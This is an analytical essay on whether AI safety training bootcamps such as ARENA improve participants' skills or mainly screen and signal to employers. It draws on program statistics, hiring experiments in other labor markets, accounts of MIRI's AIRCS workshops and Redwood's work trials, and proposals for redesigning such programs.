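In total, 22 of 143 participants, or 15 percent, finished the five-week course with a confirmed position, but at most 11 of them could have received their offers during it. All six in run 8 already had offers when the course began, as did most of the eight in run 5, whose offers were mainly for research posts and doctoral places. ARENA doesn't say when the other eight, in runs 4 and 6, received theirs, so the number who got offers during the course may be only one or two.

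Anyone who arrived with an offer would have had a safety job with or without the bootcamp, so *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are both 1. That person is included in the count of hires but doesn't increase the bootcamp's effect on employment. They may still do the job better because of what they learned.

The number of offers is also a poor measure of a run's quality. ARENA reported no confirmed offers for run 7, yet considered it arguably the most successful run of its 2025 grant period, and participants rated it higher than the runs just before and after it. Runs 5 and 8 had more offers largely because more of their participants already had one when they were admitted.

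The hiring processes that participants credited to ARENA are better evidence of an effect. There were at least five in the last three runs, and one person in run 6 also credited ARENA with a part-time role. ARENA overstates the two processes in run 8 by calling them "counterfactual placements", since neither had yet led to a job. If each had a one in four chance of succeeding, they would lead to half a job on average. Those two people might also have found other safety jobs without ARENA.

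Participants can only credit ARENA with help they know about. An employer who calls an applicant because their CV lists ARENA is unlikely to say so. The last day is also too early to judge, because most participants were still applying for jobs or hadn't started, and a hiring process can easily last longer than the course. One reader of the report on run 4 was impressed that four people had completed hiring processes in about four weeks, and asked how ARENA did it and what would have happened otherwise. Some of the four may have applied before they arrived.

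A survey a year later would pick up more jobs, but capable people who want to work in AI safety may well find a job within a year anyway. ARENA would need to know how similar people fared without the course. It accepted 26 people across runs 5 to 8 who did not attend the run they had applied for, about as many as in a whole cohort. Comparing them with attendees could mislead, because their reasons for not attending can also affect their careers. One person accepted for run 6 took another job instead, and three others deferred to run 7 and attended then.

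### The argument over signalling

ARENA's critics and staff have argued in public about how much it adds. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, an essay by a former teaching assistant, argues that the program's biggest benefit to the field seems to be as a signal to other programs. It gives two reasons: many participants have done safety research before they arrive, and four graduates of the two-week ARBOx course went on to selective fellowships.

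The number of experienced researchers varies a lot from run to run. When ARENA counted participants by occupation, it found eight alignment researchers in run 5, one in run 6 and three in run 7. In run 8, eight participants came from safety work or fellowships, bringing the total to 20 of 110. These counts probably miss people who had done a research project alongside another job, so the essay's "many" may still be fair.

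It is less clear why the presence of experienced participants would be evidence of signalling. Someone with published safety research needs a certificate less than a programmer from another field does. One commenter argued along these lines that attending ARENA after MATS is no better as a signal than MATS alone. The former assistant replied that attending in that order might even count against someone, because an employer could wonder why they still needed the course. If so, these participants presumably come for something else, such as the teaching, even if the former assistant thinks they could spend the time better.

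Hindmarch, replying for ARENA, also called the prior research weak evidence. He declined to explain fully in public because the details concerned ARENA's selection process, which he didn't want applicants to game. Contrary to the essay, he thought the success of ARBOx's graduates suggested that completing a structured curriculum makes people better applicants, since ARBOx probably carries less prestige than ARENA.

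The former assistant then conceded that "signalling" might be the wrong word. Their point was that ARENA, ARBOx and the fellowships select people in similar ways, so anyone who passes one program's tests is likely to pass another's, whatever happens in between. This claim about admission screening could be true even if no fellowship considered whether an applicant had attended a bootcamp.

Nobody in the exchange said how many ARBOx graduates had applied to the fellowships. If 20 applied and each had a one-in-five chance without the course, we would expect four to get in anyway. If six applied with the same chances, four getting in would be surprising, and the course might have helped.

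The essay's argument about length is harder to answer. If ARBOx did help the four a great deal in two weeks, what do ARENA's three extra weeks add? Lester's answer is that confidence and a sense of direction come early, which weakens the case for a longer course. But getting into a fellowship is only one measure of success, and the extra weeks might help someone do better research once there, even if they make little difference to the application.

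The former assistant believed that people work much harder at ARENA than they otherwise would and gain from attending, so the disagreement was narrower than the word "signalling" made it seem. The main dispute was whether they would gain more from four weeks of short research projects. Lester called the signalling account incomplete at best.

### Comparing people near the admission cutoff

During the exchange, Hindmarch said that ARENA had looked at what happened to applicants it didn't select, and that attending had an effect for people on the margin of admission. He added that signalling could explain the effect, though it was difficult to say. ARENA hasn't published the analysis, and Hindmarch didn't give the size of the effect, the number of people or the outcome ARENA measured.

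Comparing people near the margin is a sensible approach, because a comparison of everyone admitted with everyone rejected would mostly show that ARENA picks strong applicants. Suppose ARENA gives each applicant a score and admits those who reach a cutoff. Someone who scores 70 and gets in is probably very similar to someone who scores 69 and doesn't. If the first is much more likely to have a safety job a year later, attendance is the likely reason. Written out, the effect is

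lim(*s*↓*c*) E[*Y* | *s*] − lim(*s*↑*c*) E[*Y* | *s*],

where *s* is the score, *c* is the cutoff and *Y* is 1 for people who later have a safety job. E[*Y* | *s*] is the share of people with score *s* who have one. The formula takes that share just above the cutoff and subtracts the share just below it.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff gives the total effect of getting in. It can't separate the effect of the skills learned from the effect of the signal to employers, because admission brings both. If the cutoff is 70, an applicant who scores 70 gets five weeks of teaching, new contacts and a line on their CV, while an applicant who scores 69 gets none of these.

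As an invented example, suppose that ARENA's course teaches nothing, and that 60 percent of the people it admits would do well in a safety job, compared with 20 percent of those it rejects. An applicant right at the cutoff has a 40 percent chance of doing well whether or not they get in. Employers can't see the admission scores, so they assume a 60 percent chance if the applicant gets in, as they would for any other graduate, and 20 percent if not. The applicant will get far more interviews with a place than without one, so comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff will show a big effect even though nobody's ability changed.

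The small number of applicants near the cutoff is another problem. Suppose 40 percent of people just above the cutoff later find a safety job and 20 percent of those just below it do. With 40 people on each side, the standard error of the difference would be 10 percentage points, so the gap would barely reach the usual significance threshold of about two standard errors. If each run supplied five people on each side, ARENA would need eight runs to reach that sample size. Including applicants further from the cutoff would enlarge the sample but make the two groups less alike.

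The result would also apply only to people near the cutoff. Someone who comfortably passes the entry test may need the course less, or learn more from it. Rejected applicants can attend another bootcamp or get into a later run of ARENA, which would make ARENA look less useful than it is.

### Studies that could separate skill from signal

The cutoff comparison could measure skill instead of employment. ARENA could give people on both sides of the cutoff a research task before the course and a similar one afterwards, and pay the rejected applicants for their time. If the graders didn't know who attended, the course's prestige couldn't affect their scores. Skill transfer would then be the participants' average improvement minus the rejected applicants' average improvement.

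Measuring task scores would also take far fewer people than studying jobs. An 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation requires about 63 people in each of two randomly chosen groups. If scores on the first task correlate at 0.7 with scores on the second, adjusting for the first score reduces this to about 32 per group, roughly the size of one cohort. A cutoff comparison would need more people because attendance depends on the entry score.

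ARENA could create random groups by awarding some of its places by lottery. It might admit its 15 strongest applicants directly, then offer 20 more places by lottery to the next 60. The lottery would make the winners and losers alike on average, including in ways that no entry test measures. Some winners would turn the place down, as eight of the 35 people selected for run 8 did, so a fair comparison would need to include all the winners and all the losers, whether or not they attended. If the winners were 10 percentage points more likely to find a job and 77 percent of them attended, the effect of attending would be about 13 points, as long as an offer doesn't help people who turn it down.

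To measure the signal, a program has to change what employers know without changing the teaching. Staff could write an assessment of every participant who agreed to take part, then send a randomly chosen half of the assessments to employers. Both groups would have taken the same course, so any difference in interviews or offers would come from the assessments. To measure the effect of admission itself, a program could let some successful applicants tell employers they had been accepted while they waited a year for a place. The table combines these ideas, with invented figures for the share of each group that finds a safety job during that year.

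| Group, chosen at random | Share who find a job |
|---|---|
| No place | 10% |
| Acceptance letter, course a year later | 15% |
| Course now | 22% |
| Course now, with assessment sent to employers | 30% |

In this example, the acceptance letter adds five points and the assessment adds eight. The course, which falls between the two, adds seven, but those seven include the effects of contacts, confidence and whatever employers infer from its completion, as well as any gain in skill. The blind tests would show whether skill could plausibly explain the increase.

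The drawback is that the study would need about 480 people in each of its two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the seven-point difference. ARENA would need 16 runs of 30 people to reach 480. Several bootcamps could pool their participants, or the researchers could count interviews instead of jobs, since interviews are more common. But a single program with one or two years of funding would learn more from the blind tests.

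### Experiments in other labor markets

Economists have run much larger experiments of this kind on ordinary jobs. The simplest way to test the value of information is to hire people at random and publish how they did. *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2014) did this on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. Workers spent up to ten hours copying census records into a spreadsheet. Of 3,767 people who applied at $3 an hour or less, Pallais offered jobs to 952 chosen at random and turned down the rest.

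Everyone hired got a public rating from one to five. Half got only a vague comment with their rating. In the other half, people who scored at least four got a detailed comment on their speed and accuracy, and on whether they had followed instructions and met the deadline.

A 2013 version of the paper reports that among applicants who had never had a job on oDesk, only 12 percent of those turned down found any work there in the next two months, compared with 30 percent of those offered a job with a vague comment. Their average earnings rose from about $10 to $27, not counting the experimental job. For applicants with previous oDesk jobs, the vague comment made no clear difference, but the detailed one did. Those who received it earned $187 on average, compared with $101 for those who received the vague one.

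Pallais had good reasons to think that learning didn't cause these gains. The workers got no training and worked for only 7.6 hours on average, and both groups did the same task. The timing also helped to rule out the hiring itself as the cause. For more than a week, other employers could see that Pallais had hired these workers but couldn't see their ratings, and during the week of the job the workers were no more likely than the rejected applicants to get other work. Their prospects improved as soon as the ratings appeared.

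A detailed comment could also lower a worker's later earnings. Among workers who had scored four or five, a comment saying they had missed a deadline cut later earnings by about $35, while one saying they had met it raised earnings by about $24. Employers didn't seem to react to the comments on speed and accuracy, perhaps because the deadline came first and they usually had to click to read the rest.

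The experiment shows that a newcomer's career can improve a lot when employers learn something about their work, even if the newcomer has learned nothing. This supports the idea that a bootcamp could help people without teaching them. But most ARENA participants have degrees or years of experience, so they may be more like the experienced oDesk workers. For them, a statement that they completed ARENA, such as the LinkedIn certificate it has issued since run 5, might add less than a detailed account of their work. An oDesk employer also risked only a few dollars, whereas a safety organization risks a salary and a senior researcher's time, so it may want better evidence than a short comment.

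### Certificates in South Africa

Another experiment varied who received the information. In *Job Search and Hiring with Limited Information about Workseekers' Skills*, Carranza, Garlick and colleagues (2022) gave six assessments of general skills, such as communication and numeracy, to 6,891 young Black South Africans in cities who were unemployed or had too little work. Some then received a public certificate with their name, results and the logos of the World Bank and the well-known agency that ran the tests. Others received a private certificate with the same results but no name or logo, so an employer would have little reason to trust it. A control group received no results.

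Three to four months later, people with public certificates were 5 percentage points more likely to have a job than the control group, a 17 percent increase. Their average weekly earnings were 34 percent higher. Private certificates didn't raise employment and had a smaller effect on earnings. Yet people with either certificate came to judge their own skills more accurately and changed their job search in similar ways. Learning about their skills may have helped somewhat, but employment rose only when they could prove their results to employers.

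Another 254 people received a placebo certificate, which had the name and logos but not the results. It raised an overall index of job outcomes by 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance, while the full certificate raised it by 0.12. A bootcamp certificate that records only completion resembles the placebo. But the comparison is a little unfair to ARENA. Anyone in the South African sample could have received the placebo, whereas ARENA accepts few applicants, so employers can infer something about a candidate from its name alone.

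Carranza and colleagues also sent real CVs to employers with job openings, some with certificates attached. An application was 11 percent more likely than the others to lead to an interview if it was the only one for that job with a certificate. The advantage disappeared as more of the applications included certificates. A bootcamp certificate may therefore not help much when many graduates apply for the same job.

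The benefits in South Africa probably overstate what a bootcamp certificate could do. The gain in employment was 7.6 percentage points smaller for people whose background made them more likely to have a job anyway, and bootcamp participants have much stronger records than almost anyone in that study. But the employers MATS interviewed put little trust in degrees or academic references, so they might still lack good information about bootcamp participants.

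Carranza and colleagues cite related work from other countries. In Ethiopia, Abebe and colleagues found that jobseekers can do better when both they and employers get credible information about their skills. In Uganda, Alfonsi and colleagues found that workers with formal qualifications did better than others with the same measured skills. The Ugandan result is close to the question about ARENA. It suggests that a recognized course can help its graduates find work even if people who studied elsewhere know just as much, though it doesn't show that the course taught them nothing.

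### If the number of jobs is fixed

A program can help its graduates' careers and still do little for AI safety. Suppose safety organizations have ten junior posts to fill, and a bootcamp helps four of its graduates get hired. Four other applicants who would have been hired now aren't. Their losses cancel out the graduates' gains, so the bootcamp's total effect across all applicants, the sum of *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, is zero. Even a study that assigned bootcamp places by a perfect lottery would miss this if it followed only the people in the lottery.

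The field still benefits if the graduates do better work than the people they displaced. The gain is

*m* × *t* × (*v*₁ − *v*₀) − *C*,

where *m* is the number of posts that go to different people, *t* is how many years they stay, *v*₁ and *v*₀ are the yearly value of the graduates' work and of the displaced applicants' work, and *C* is the cost of the bootcamp.

At the earlier estimate of $10,000 per participant, a bootcamp for 30 people costs $300,000. Suppose four graduates each spend three years in a job that someone else would otherwise have held. To cover the bootcamp's cost, each graduate's work must be worth at least $25,000 a year more than the displaced person's, or about a sixth of a $150,000 salary. If the difference is $40,000 a year, the field gains $180,000 overall, and if it is $10,000, the field loses $180,000. If the graduates were no better and employers preferred them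 only because the bootcamp was on their CVs, the field loses the entire $300,000. The number of placements is four in all of these cases, so it doesn't show whether the bootcamp was worth its cost.

This calculation assumes that the displaced applicants do nothing else for AI safety. The bootcamp looks better if they find other useful work in the field, and worse if they use the same skills to build more powerful AI systems without working on safety.

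Better sorting can also help without displacing anyone. Suppose one candidate would produce work worth 10 in interpretability and 6 in evaluations, while another would produce 5 and 9. The total is 11 if each takes the wrong job and 19 if they swap. Carranza and colleagues found signs of such matching in South Africa, where employers differed a lot in which skills they ranked highest. They noted that displacement is more likely when information helps employers compete for the same few people. AI safety may be closer to that case, since the employers MATS interviewed mostly wanted the same qualities, independence and research taste.

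The number of jobs isn't always fixed either. On oDesk, the people Pallais had hired later worked about 1,010 more hours a week together, while total work on the site rose by an estimated 950 hours. That would mean only about 6 percent of their extra hours displaced other people's work, although the estimate depends on comparing types of job that were more and less affected. *Computer-Mediated Matchmaking* (Horton, 2012) tested automatic recommendations of candidates to employers in an online labor market, and the share of vacancies filled rose by nearly 17 percent in one group. Better information can lead to extra hires when employers would otherwise leave posts empty because they can't find anyone suitable.

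Senior researchers' time often limits how many people an AI safety organization can hire. Suppose four senior researchers can together supervise 12 junior colleagues who need a normal amount of help. If a third of new hires need twice that much, the organization can take only nine people, because three of them take up the time of six. If a bootcamp identifies candidates who need only the normal amount, or teaches the others enough to reach that level, the organization can hire 12. Those three extra hires would displace no one, as long as funders paid their salaries.

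## What being assessed does to participants

Staff can tell who needs little supervision only by noticing who asks for help. But participants who know this have a reason to keep their questions to themselves, and asking questions is one of the main ways they learn. A course that both teaches and assesses may therefore do each less well than a course that does only one.

The harm depends on what participants think they could lose. Suppose asking a question would save a participant an hour of confusion, but they think there is a 1 percent chance that asking will lose them a job worth $50,000 more to them than their next best option. The expected cost of asking is $500, which is more than most people would pay to save an hour. The participant acts on this belief even if the staff don't hold questions against anyone.

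### Recruiting at the AIRCS workshops

The best-documented case is AIRCS, the workshop series from which MIRI typically drew its hires and job trials in 2019. CFAR (2019), which ran the workshops with MIRI, wrote that they were meant both to recruit and to train programmers for alignment research. About half the teaching was on reasoning and half on the alignment problem. By December 2019, MIRI had hired six attendees. Twelve attendees had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research. CFAR believed the workshops had helped bring about nine of these, but said it couldn't estimate with any confidence what people would have done otherwise. CFAR also hoped MIRI would make better hires because it knew the candidates better.

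Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, said it wanted to know people well before offering them a job because its engineers chose much of their own work, and so had to understand the whole project, and because small differences in competence seemed to produce large differences in output. Shlegeris had come to favor internships or trials before full-time offers, and to give more weight to whether a person would do well in such a self-directed job. Hiring this way was slow, and in the year after November 2018 MIRI hired about five engineers instead of the ten or so it had expected.

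Shlegeris also handled admissions to AIRCS, taught at the workshops and did most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineers. An applicant who asked him a question at a workshop could therefore be talking to someone who would help decide whether to hire them.

### One applicant's account

MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to a review of the workshop and the application process by Arthur Milchior, a logician who had been through both. Milchior had done postdoctoral research on logic and automata theory and programmed from time to time. He had read some of MIRI's work but wasn't convinced that AI was a serious danger, and he said so in his first interview. His application for an internship went through five stages:

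1. He took an online quiz, which he found extremely easy.
2. He had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. The first was about his background and his reasons for applying, and the second consisted of technical questions and a short programming exercise.
3. He spent 14 hours over two days on a programming task. MIRI paid him for it, at a rate that made two hours worth more than a day of a French doctoral salary.
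4. He attended AIRCS for four days and five nights.
5. About half a week later, Shlegeris told him that MIRI didn't want to take his application further for the time being.

Milchior found the fourth stage very awkward. The workshop included "circling", a group exercise in which people try to describe their feelings. As he understood it, he was supposed to be as honest as possible about his feelings while MIRI was deciding whether to take him on. (Shlegeris thought this was a poor description of circling.) In other classes, participants practiced reasoning techniques on a personal problem. One of Milchior's biggest problems was that he needed a job, and the instructor helping him with it might have a say in whether he got one. On the last day, the organizers asked him to fill in a feedback form before he knew their decision.

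Milchior had hoped to find out what MIRI would want a developer to do, but he didn't ask because it seemed in bad taste to remind people why he had come. After a talk on when AI might match the human brain, Shlegeris asked the group what was wrong with the argument. Milchior had a long objection but gave only part of it, because the rest was hard to put into words and he doubted it would help his application. During a trip to the beach, he told Shlegeris that it was hard to attend a workshop that was also a job interview. He would have liked to know at once if MIRI had already decided against him, but he said he wasn't asking, because he thought asking would lower his chances.

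This hurt both the teaching and the assessment. A teacher could have answered the question about developers, and an assessor trying to understand Milchior's thinking would have wanted to hear the whole objection.

Milchior did openly doubt that the risk from AI was as high as the staff believed, and one staff member told him that his questions showed he didn't really understand it. He suspected that these doubts had counted against him, although nobody gave him a full explanation.

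Milchior's account is one person's memory of an intense few days, and he wrote part of it after the rejection. Several people who were there corrected his version of what they had said, and he accepted that he had got some things wrong. One commenter thought most people at such events manage to ignore the effect on their job prospects, and that Milchior had felt it more than most. Milchior was also glad to have gone, and meant the review to be positive overall.

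### What the workshop told MIRI

Shlegeris replied in public, after letting Milchior read the comment first. He wrote that Milchior was smart and a good programmer, and had done well on the two-day task. Shlegeris had thought this very likely, so the invitation to the workshop hadn't depended on the result. But his best guess before the workshop was that Milchior didn't yet know enough about AI safety to fit in at MIRI right away. Inviting him was a gamble, and the workshop decided the matter by suggesting that the guess had been right.

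The paid task measured coding, while the workshop measured knowledge of the field and fit with MIRI. These overlap little, so combining them is sensible in principle. But in Milchior's case the workshop only confirmed what Shlegeris already believed, and another hour on the phone about AI risk might have done the same for much less money. The best argument for the workshop is that four days among researchers could show how quickly a newcomer learns the subject, if the newcomer feels free to ask about it, while a call shows only what someone knows that day.

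Shlegeris agreed that the arrangement was awkward and wished there were a better one. He tried to be as open with applicants as possible, which included warning them about the awkwardness. Milchior thought he might have forgotten the warning. But he didn't remember hearing about the doubt over his background, and said it would have helped him to know, because he could have spent the weeks before the workshop reading about alignment.

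Anna Salamon of CFAR, who taught at the workshop, added that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program for MIRI, and that the organizers hoped participants would go on to many kinds of safety work. CFAR's figures support this, since some graduates took jobs at other organizations, including OpenAI. This broader purpose didn't make the workshop easier for an applicant, though. A member of MIRI's staff had told Milchior to think of it as a place to socialize and perhaps network, but he couldn't take that advice as participants who weren't applying could, because MIRI based its decision on what happened there.

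Recruitment also seems to have kept the workshops going. MIRI paid their direct costs and lent researchers as teachers. It had planned ten workshops for 2020, but the pandemic stopped them. Salamon wrote in 2021 that they hadn't resumed mainly because MIRI had ended the research programs it was hiring for.

### Research on learning while being judged

In experiments, psychologists have found the same reluctance to ask for help. In 1995 Ruth Butler and Orna Neuman gave Israeli second and sixth graders puzzles and let them ask for help. They presented the puzzles to some children as a chance to learn and to others as a measure of ability. Children who thought they were there to learn asked for help more often. Those in the other group who didn't ask tended to say they were trying to avoid looking incompetent.

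Adults hide mistakes too. A 1996 study of eight hospital units by the organizational researcher Amy Edmondson found, contrary to her expectation, that units with more open managers had more drug errors on record. The apparent reason was that nurses in the other units were afraid to report theirs. Judging the units by their recorded errors would have been misleading. A bootcamp that judged participants by the mistakes its staff happened to see could likewise favor people who are good at hiding them.

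In 1999 Edmondson published a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. On teams where people believed their colleagues wouldn't hold a mistake against them, they were more likely to ask for help and discuss errors, and these teams performed better. The study can't show that feeling safe caused the better work, since a team that is doing well has less to be afraid of.

Taking tests can help people learn. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read short passages, then either reread them or wrote down what they could remember. A week later they recalled 56 percent of the material they had tested themselves on and 42 percent of the material they had reread. Their careers didn't depend on the results. The tests in ARENA's notebooks also have low stakes, because a participant can fail one repeatedly and only their partner will know. The harm probably comes from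 being assessed in front of people whose opinions matter to participants, so a bootcamp could have many tests and still be a comfortable place to learn.

None of these people were at a bootcamp, and adults who have chosen a difficult course may be bolder than schoolchildren. Elizabeth Barnes of ARC Evals praised the teaching at MLAB, even though Redwood was hiring from it. But her praise doesn't show how the participants who wanted a job at Redwood felt, and they had the most to lose.

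### Redwood's work trials

A work trial isn't presented as a course, so candidates at least know that the employer is judging them, but it can still be hard on them. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), an anonymous essay by two technical safety researchers and several other people, criticized how Redwood Research ran its trials. Trials at similar organizations usually lasted weeks, but some of Redwood's lasted several months, and the longest the critics knew of lasted four. Several candidates had found the pressure and uncertainty stressful, because people on trial constantly feel evaluated.

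The critics conceded that trials are among the more reliable ways for an employer and a candidate to find out whether they suit each other, and that the stress might be worthwhile. They asked Redwood to standardize the length of trials, give candidates clear expectations and formal reviews, and make offers sooner.

Even employers have a fairly strong reason to prefer shorter trials. Suppose one month of observation has a validity of 0.40 and a reliability of 0.8. By the formula for longer tests, four months of the same kind of observation would have a validity of 0.43. The candidate would face three more months of uncertainty for a 0.03 gain in validity. A longer trial makes more sense if the later months show something new, such as how a person copes when a project fails.

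The essay relied on private conversations, gave few numbers, and warned readers not to assume its writers were unbiased. Redwood saw a draft before publication. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied that the organization had tried to grow too fast and that this had contributed to some people having an unexpectedly bad time there, but he didn't discuss the trials in particular. Another commenter had learned from an automated email that a short-term contract with Redwood had ended early. After talking to Shlegeris, who was by then at Redwood, the commenter blamed poor communication.

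According to the essay, Redwood also recruited almost entirely from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Any assessment has higher stakes in a small community, because a candidate who makes a bad impression on one employer may worry that the others will hear of it. The hiring managers MATS interviewed did say they relied heavily on the opinions of colleagues they trusted. The critics stayed anonymous because they thought signing the essay would be professionally unwise.

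Some people felt judged even when no one was formally assessing them. About ten people told the critics that they felt pressure to conform or defer to others at Constellation, the shared office that Redwood ran, for example in conversations over lunch. Five of them were members of the office. In the comments, the critics, posting as Omega, described this as a feeling that people had to behave as funders and senior staff wanted. One reader objected that every workplace puts some pressure on people, and the critics agreed that the complaint was hard to judge. Barnes, who worked in the office and was friendly with Redwood's staff, had never felt she needed to defer to anyone.

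If the complaint is right, being assessed affects one of the main benefits of a bootcamp, the lunches with people from safety organizations. A participant who hopes to work for someone at the table may be less willing to admit they don't follow the conversation.

### Who cannot attend

A residential program assesses only people who can attend. Applicants to the *MIRI Summer Fellows Program* (2019), which MIRI and CFAR ran together, had to be able to stay on site and keep largely free of distractions, with no major appointments in other cities or large deadlines just after the program. Parents of young children could rarely promise this, and many people with demanding jobs couldn't either.

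ARENA lasts five weeks, and successful applicants to its eighth run had less than six weeks' notice. In that time, someone from abroad might have to obtain a visa, arrange leave from work and find care for a relative. Whether a person can do all this in time has nothing to do with their research ability.

Participants who quit a job to attend a five-week course may also have more reason to hide confusion than those with a job to return to, because they may badly need the course to lead to an offer.

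TARA, the Saturday course in Australia, aimed to reach people who can't leave their work, studies or families for months. It announced its first run, in 2025, only about seven weeks before the start but still received 46 applications for 21 places. Participants included full-time software engineers, students and academic researchers. They studied for an average of 3 hours and 25 minutes a week outside the Saturday sessions.

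The course has grown since. Kyriacos (2026), in *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*, reported that TARA had accepted about 75 people in six cities, including Sydney and Tokyo, for its first round of 2026. Nine places were still open after the original January deadline, so those cities may not have had many more suitable applicants. For the second round, TARA (2026) planned to recruit in twelve cities, including Delhi, Bangalore and Taipei, and to run the course where it found the most applicants and the strongest ones.

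TARA's first run cost 899 Australian dollars per participant, or about US$580, compared with roughly $10,000 at ARENA. TARA expects later runs to cost more, since volunteers did much of the organizing for the first and two hosts provided free rooms. The first run also had a shorter syllabus and only one teaching assistant, who worked remotely.

In 2025, TARA chose participants from their written applications, without an interview or a coding test. This spared applicants one kind of judgment but made the teaching harder, because some participants felt held back by partners of a very different level. The organizers are considering adding both for that reason. Screening before a course can therefore help the teaching, and it needn't make participants afraid to ask questions during it.

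Of the 15 graduates TARA later traced, nine had won a fellowship or a safety role within a year. If none of the four untraced graduates did, the share falls from 60 percent to 47 percent. Some of the nine would have succeeded anyway, but the figure shows that safety organizations want some of the people who can spare only their Saturdays. By the time of TARA's first report, three graduates had found part-time safety roles thanks to experience from their course projects. TARA had encouraged everyone to publish their project as a blog post or as code, which an employer could judge without having watched any of the exercises.

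## How to design a program that screens, teaches or does both

Organizers who think bootcamps mainly screen people should run a different course from those who think bootcamps mainly teach. The table shows how each aim would affect the main design choices. The last column covers the view that participants mainly gain self-knowledge and contacts.

| | To screen | To teach | To test fit and meet people |
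|---|---|---|---|
| Entry bar | Applicants whose ability is in doubt | Applicants with the most to learn | Applicants unsure about the field |
| Length | Until staff stop changing their minds about people | Until participants can do the work unaided | A few days to two weeks |
| Tasks | The same realistic task for everyone | Exercises with help and second attempts | Short samples of several jobs |
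| Who watches | At least two assessors who don't teach | Teaching assistants | Nobody |
| What goes on record | Scores on a common scale, with examples | Where people get stuck | Participants' own weekly ratings of their interest |
| Who sees it | Employers, if the participant agrees | The participant and the teaching staff | The participant |
| What counts as success | Scores predict later work better than the entry test did | Participants improve more than similar people who didn't attend | People choose better careers, inside the field or outside it |

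### Where the aims conflict

The goals of screening and teaching conflict from admissions onward. An employer that is already 95 percent sure about someone gains little by watching them for four weeks, so a screening program should admit people whose applications are hard to judge. A teaching program should admit the people who will improve most, even if their ability is obvious. ARENA's eighth run included people from particle physics, neuroscience and epidemiology. A physicist with an excellent coding score and no knowledge of reinforcement learning would be an ideal student, but after four weeks of observation an employer might have learned little it couldn't have guessed. Someone with a poor coding score and an impressive open-source project is a much better candidate for screening.

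Help from staff causes another conflict between teaching and screening. After its eighth run, ARENA was considering letting participants book one-to-one sessions with teaching assistants and adding group sessions on the hardest afternoons. Both would probably improve the teaching, but an assessor might then have to compare someone who had an hour of private help with someone who had none. ARENA's pairing algorithm has a similar drawback, because a participant who usually works with a well-matched partner may look better than they would with an ordinary colleague.

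A screening program needs many participants because each one gives employers more choice, but in a teaching program each extra participant leaves the teaching assistants less time for everyone else.

### Four-week trials

Some of the employers that MATS Research interviewed wanted four-week trials purely for hiring. The format would supposedly let them see four to five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship would, but the candidates would produce less research.

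The shorter length accounts for only part of that increase. Three four-week trials fit into 12 weeks, so seeing four or five times as many people also means taking on a third to two thirds more of them at once. Each person would get less of a supervisor's time, which is these employers' scarcest resource.

Yet some interviewees found even three months too short to judge independence. This complaint is compatible with the request if the two concern different decisions. Four weeks is long enough for an employer to find out that someone writes careless code or doesn't suit the way a team works, but too short to find out much about independence. Almost anyone can look independent for a month on a problem that a supervisor chose well.

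Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, already uses a short trial to choose people for a longer program. In *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, Nanda (2025) asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice. About 32 would join a paid five-week online program, preparing part-time for three weeks and then doing full-time research in pairs for two. About eight, chosen largely on that research, would go on to 12 weeks of research in person. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced another five-week program of about the same size for February and March 2026.

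Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week during the 12 weeks, or six hours a week for four pairs. Meeting 16 pairs that often would take 24 hours a week, so participants in the five-week program mostly direct themselves. Nanda warns that this works badly for some people. Self-direction favors the people employers want, those who need little supervision, but it may also screen out people who would have become independent after a few months of guidance.

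Five of the eight people Nanda chose for an earlier cohort had hardly worked on interpretability before, and some had produced notable research by halfway through the program. The method can therefore find people whose CVs would not have stood out. Nobody knows how the people Nanda turned down would have done with the same mentor.

MATS offers a funded extension after the main program, which gives mentors more time to judge how independently fellows work. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports that roughly 80 percent of applicants to the extension have been accepted recently, so mentors can observe most fellows for longer, but the extension isn't very selective.

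A candidate who applied to three organizations, each with its own four-week trial, would spend 12 weeks in trials. A bootcamp could spare candidates this repetition by ending with one assessed project whose results several employers agreed to accept.

### Weekly research sprints

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* would replace most of ARENA's exercises with research projects. An optional first week would cover practical research skills, such as estimating how much computing power an experiment needs, coding with AI agents and managing a project. Participants would then do three one-week projects, one each on interpretability, evaluations and model organisms (AI models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to study it). In the last week they would choose their own topic or contribute to open-source software.

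Applicants would already have to know ARENA's existing material, which an automated quiz would check. For a local version, the essay suggests 30 questions on four notebooks, with a pass mark of 80 percent. MATS fellows would mentor one project each, which would also give them practice at mentoring.

The essay presents the plan as a better way to teach, but it would also help employers. Anyone who said they had attended would have to share their projects, so a person who cheated on the quiz would still have to explain weak ones. Several projects are also a fairer test than one, because a participant may have bad luck with a single idea. If the score for one project has a reliability of 0.4, the average of four has a reliability of 0.73. However, four one-week projects reveal less about persistence than one four-week project.

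ARENA's staff and other readers liked the idea, but mostly as an addition to ARENA. Hindmarch thought less structured work would need more help from teaching assistants, whereas the plan was meant to do without them. Another commenter expected participants to arrive rusty and lose hours to software problems each time the topic changed. The organizers would then have to supply narrow projects of 20 to 30 hours with clear goals, which would leave participants fewer of the decisions the plan was meant to let them practice.

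The entry requirement drew the most serious objection. One commenter calculated that someone completing one notebook every two weeks would need most of a year to qualify. The essay's author replied that people can get most of the value without finishing everything. The author had completed only two of the five large interpretability notebooks as a participant, and later taught that week after skimming the others. This is good evidence that nobody needs every notebook, but the author, unlike ARENA's usual applicants, had already taken the course by then.

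A course could keep the exercises and include more research. In the second ARBOx course, participants spent the last three of ten days on a project. ARENA added a hackathon in its eighth run, which participants liked because it gave them a project besides the capstone. Some people in each of ARENA's last two runs wanted a longer capstone. Three weeks of exercises followed by two weeks of research would suit them, and people who already know the exercises could join only for the research.

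### Structured evaluations by mentors

The employers also asked for a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers could then compare people who had worked with different mentors, which ordinary references don't allow.

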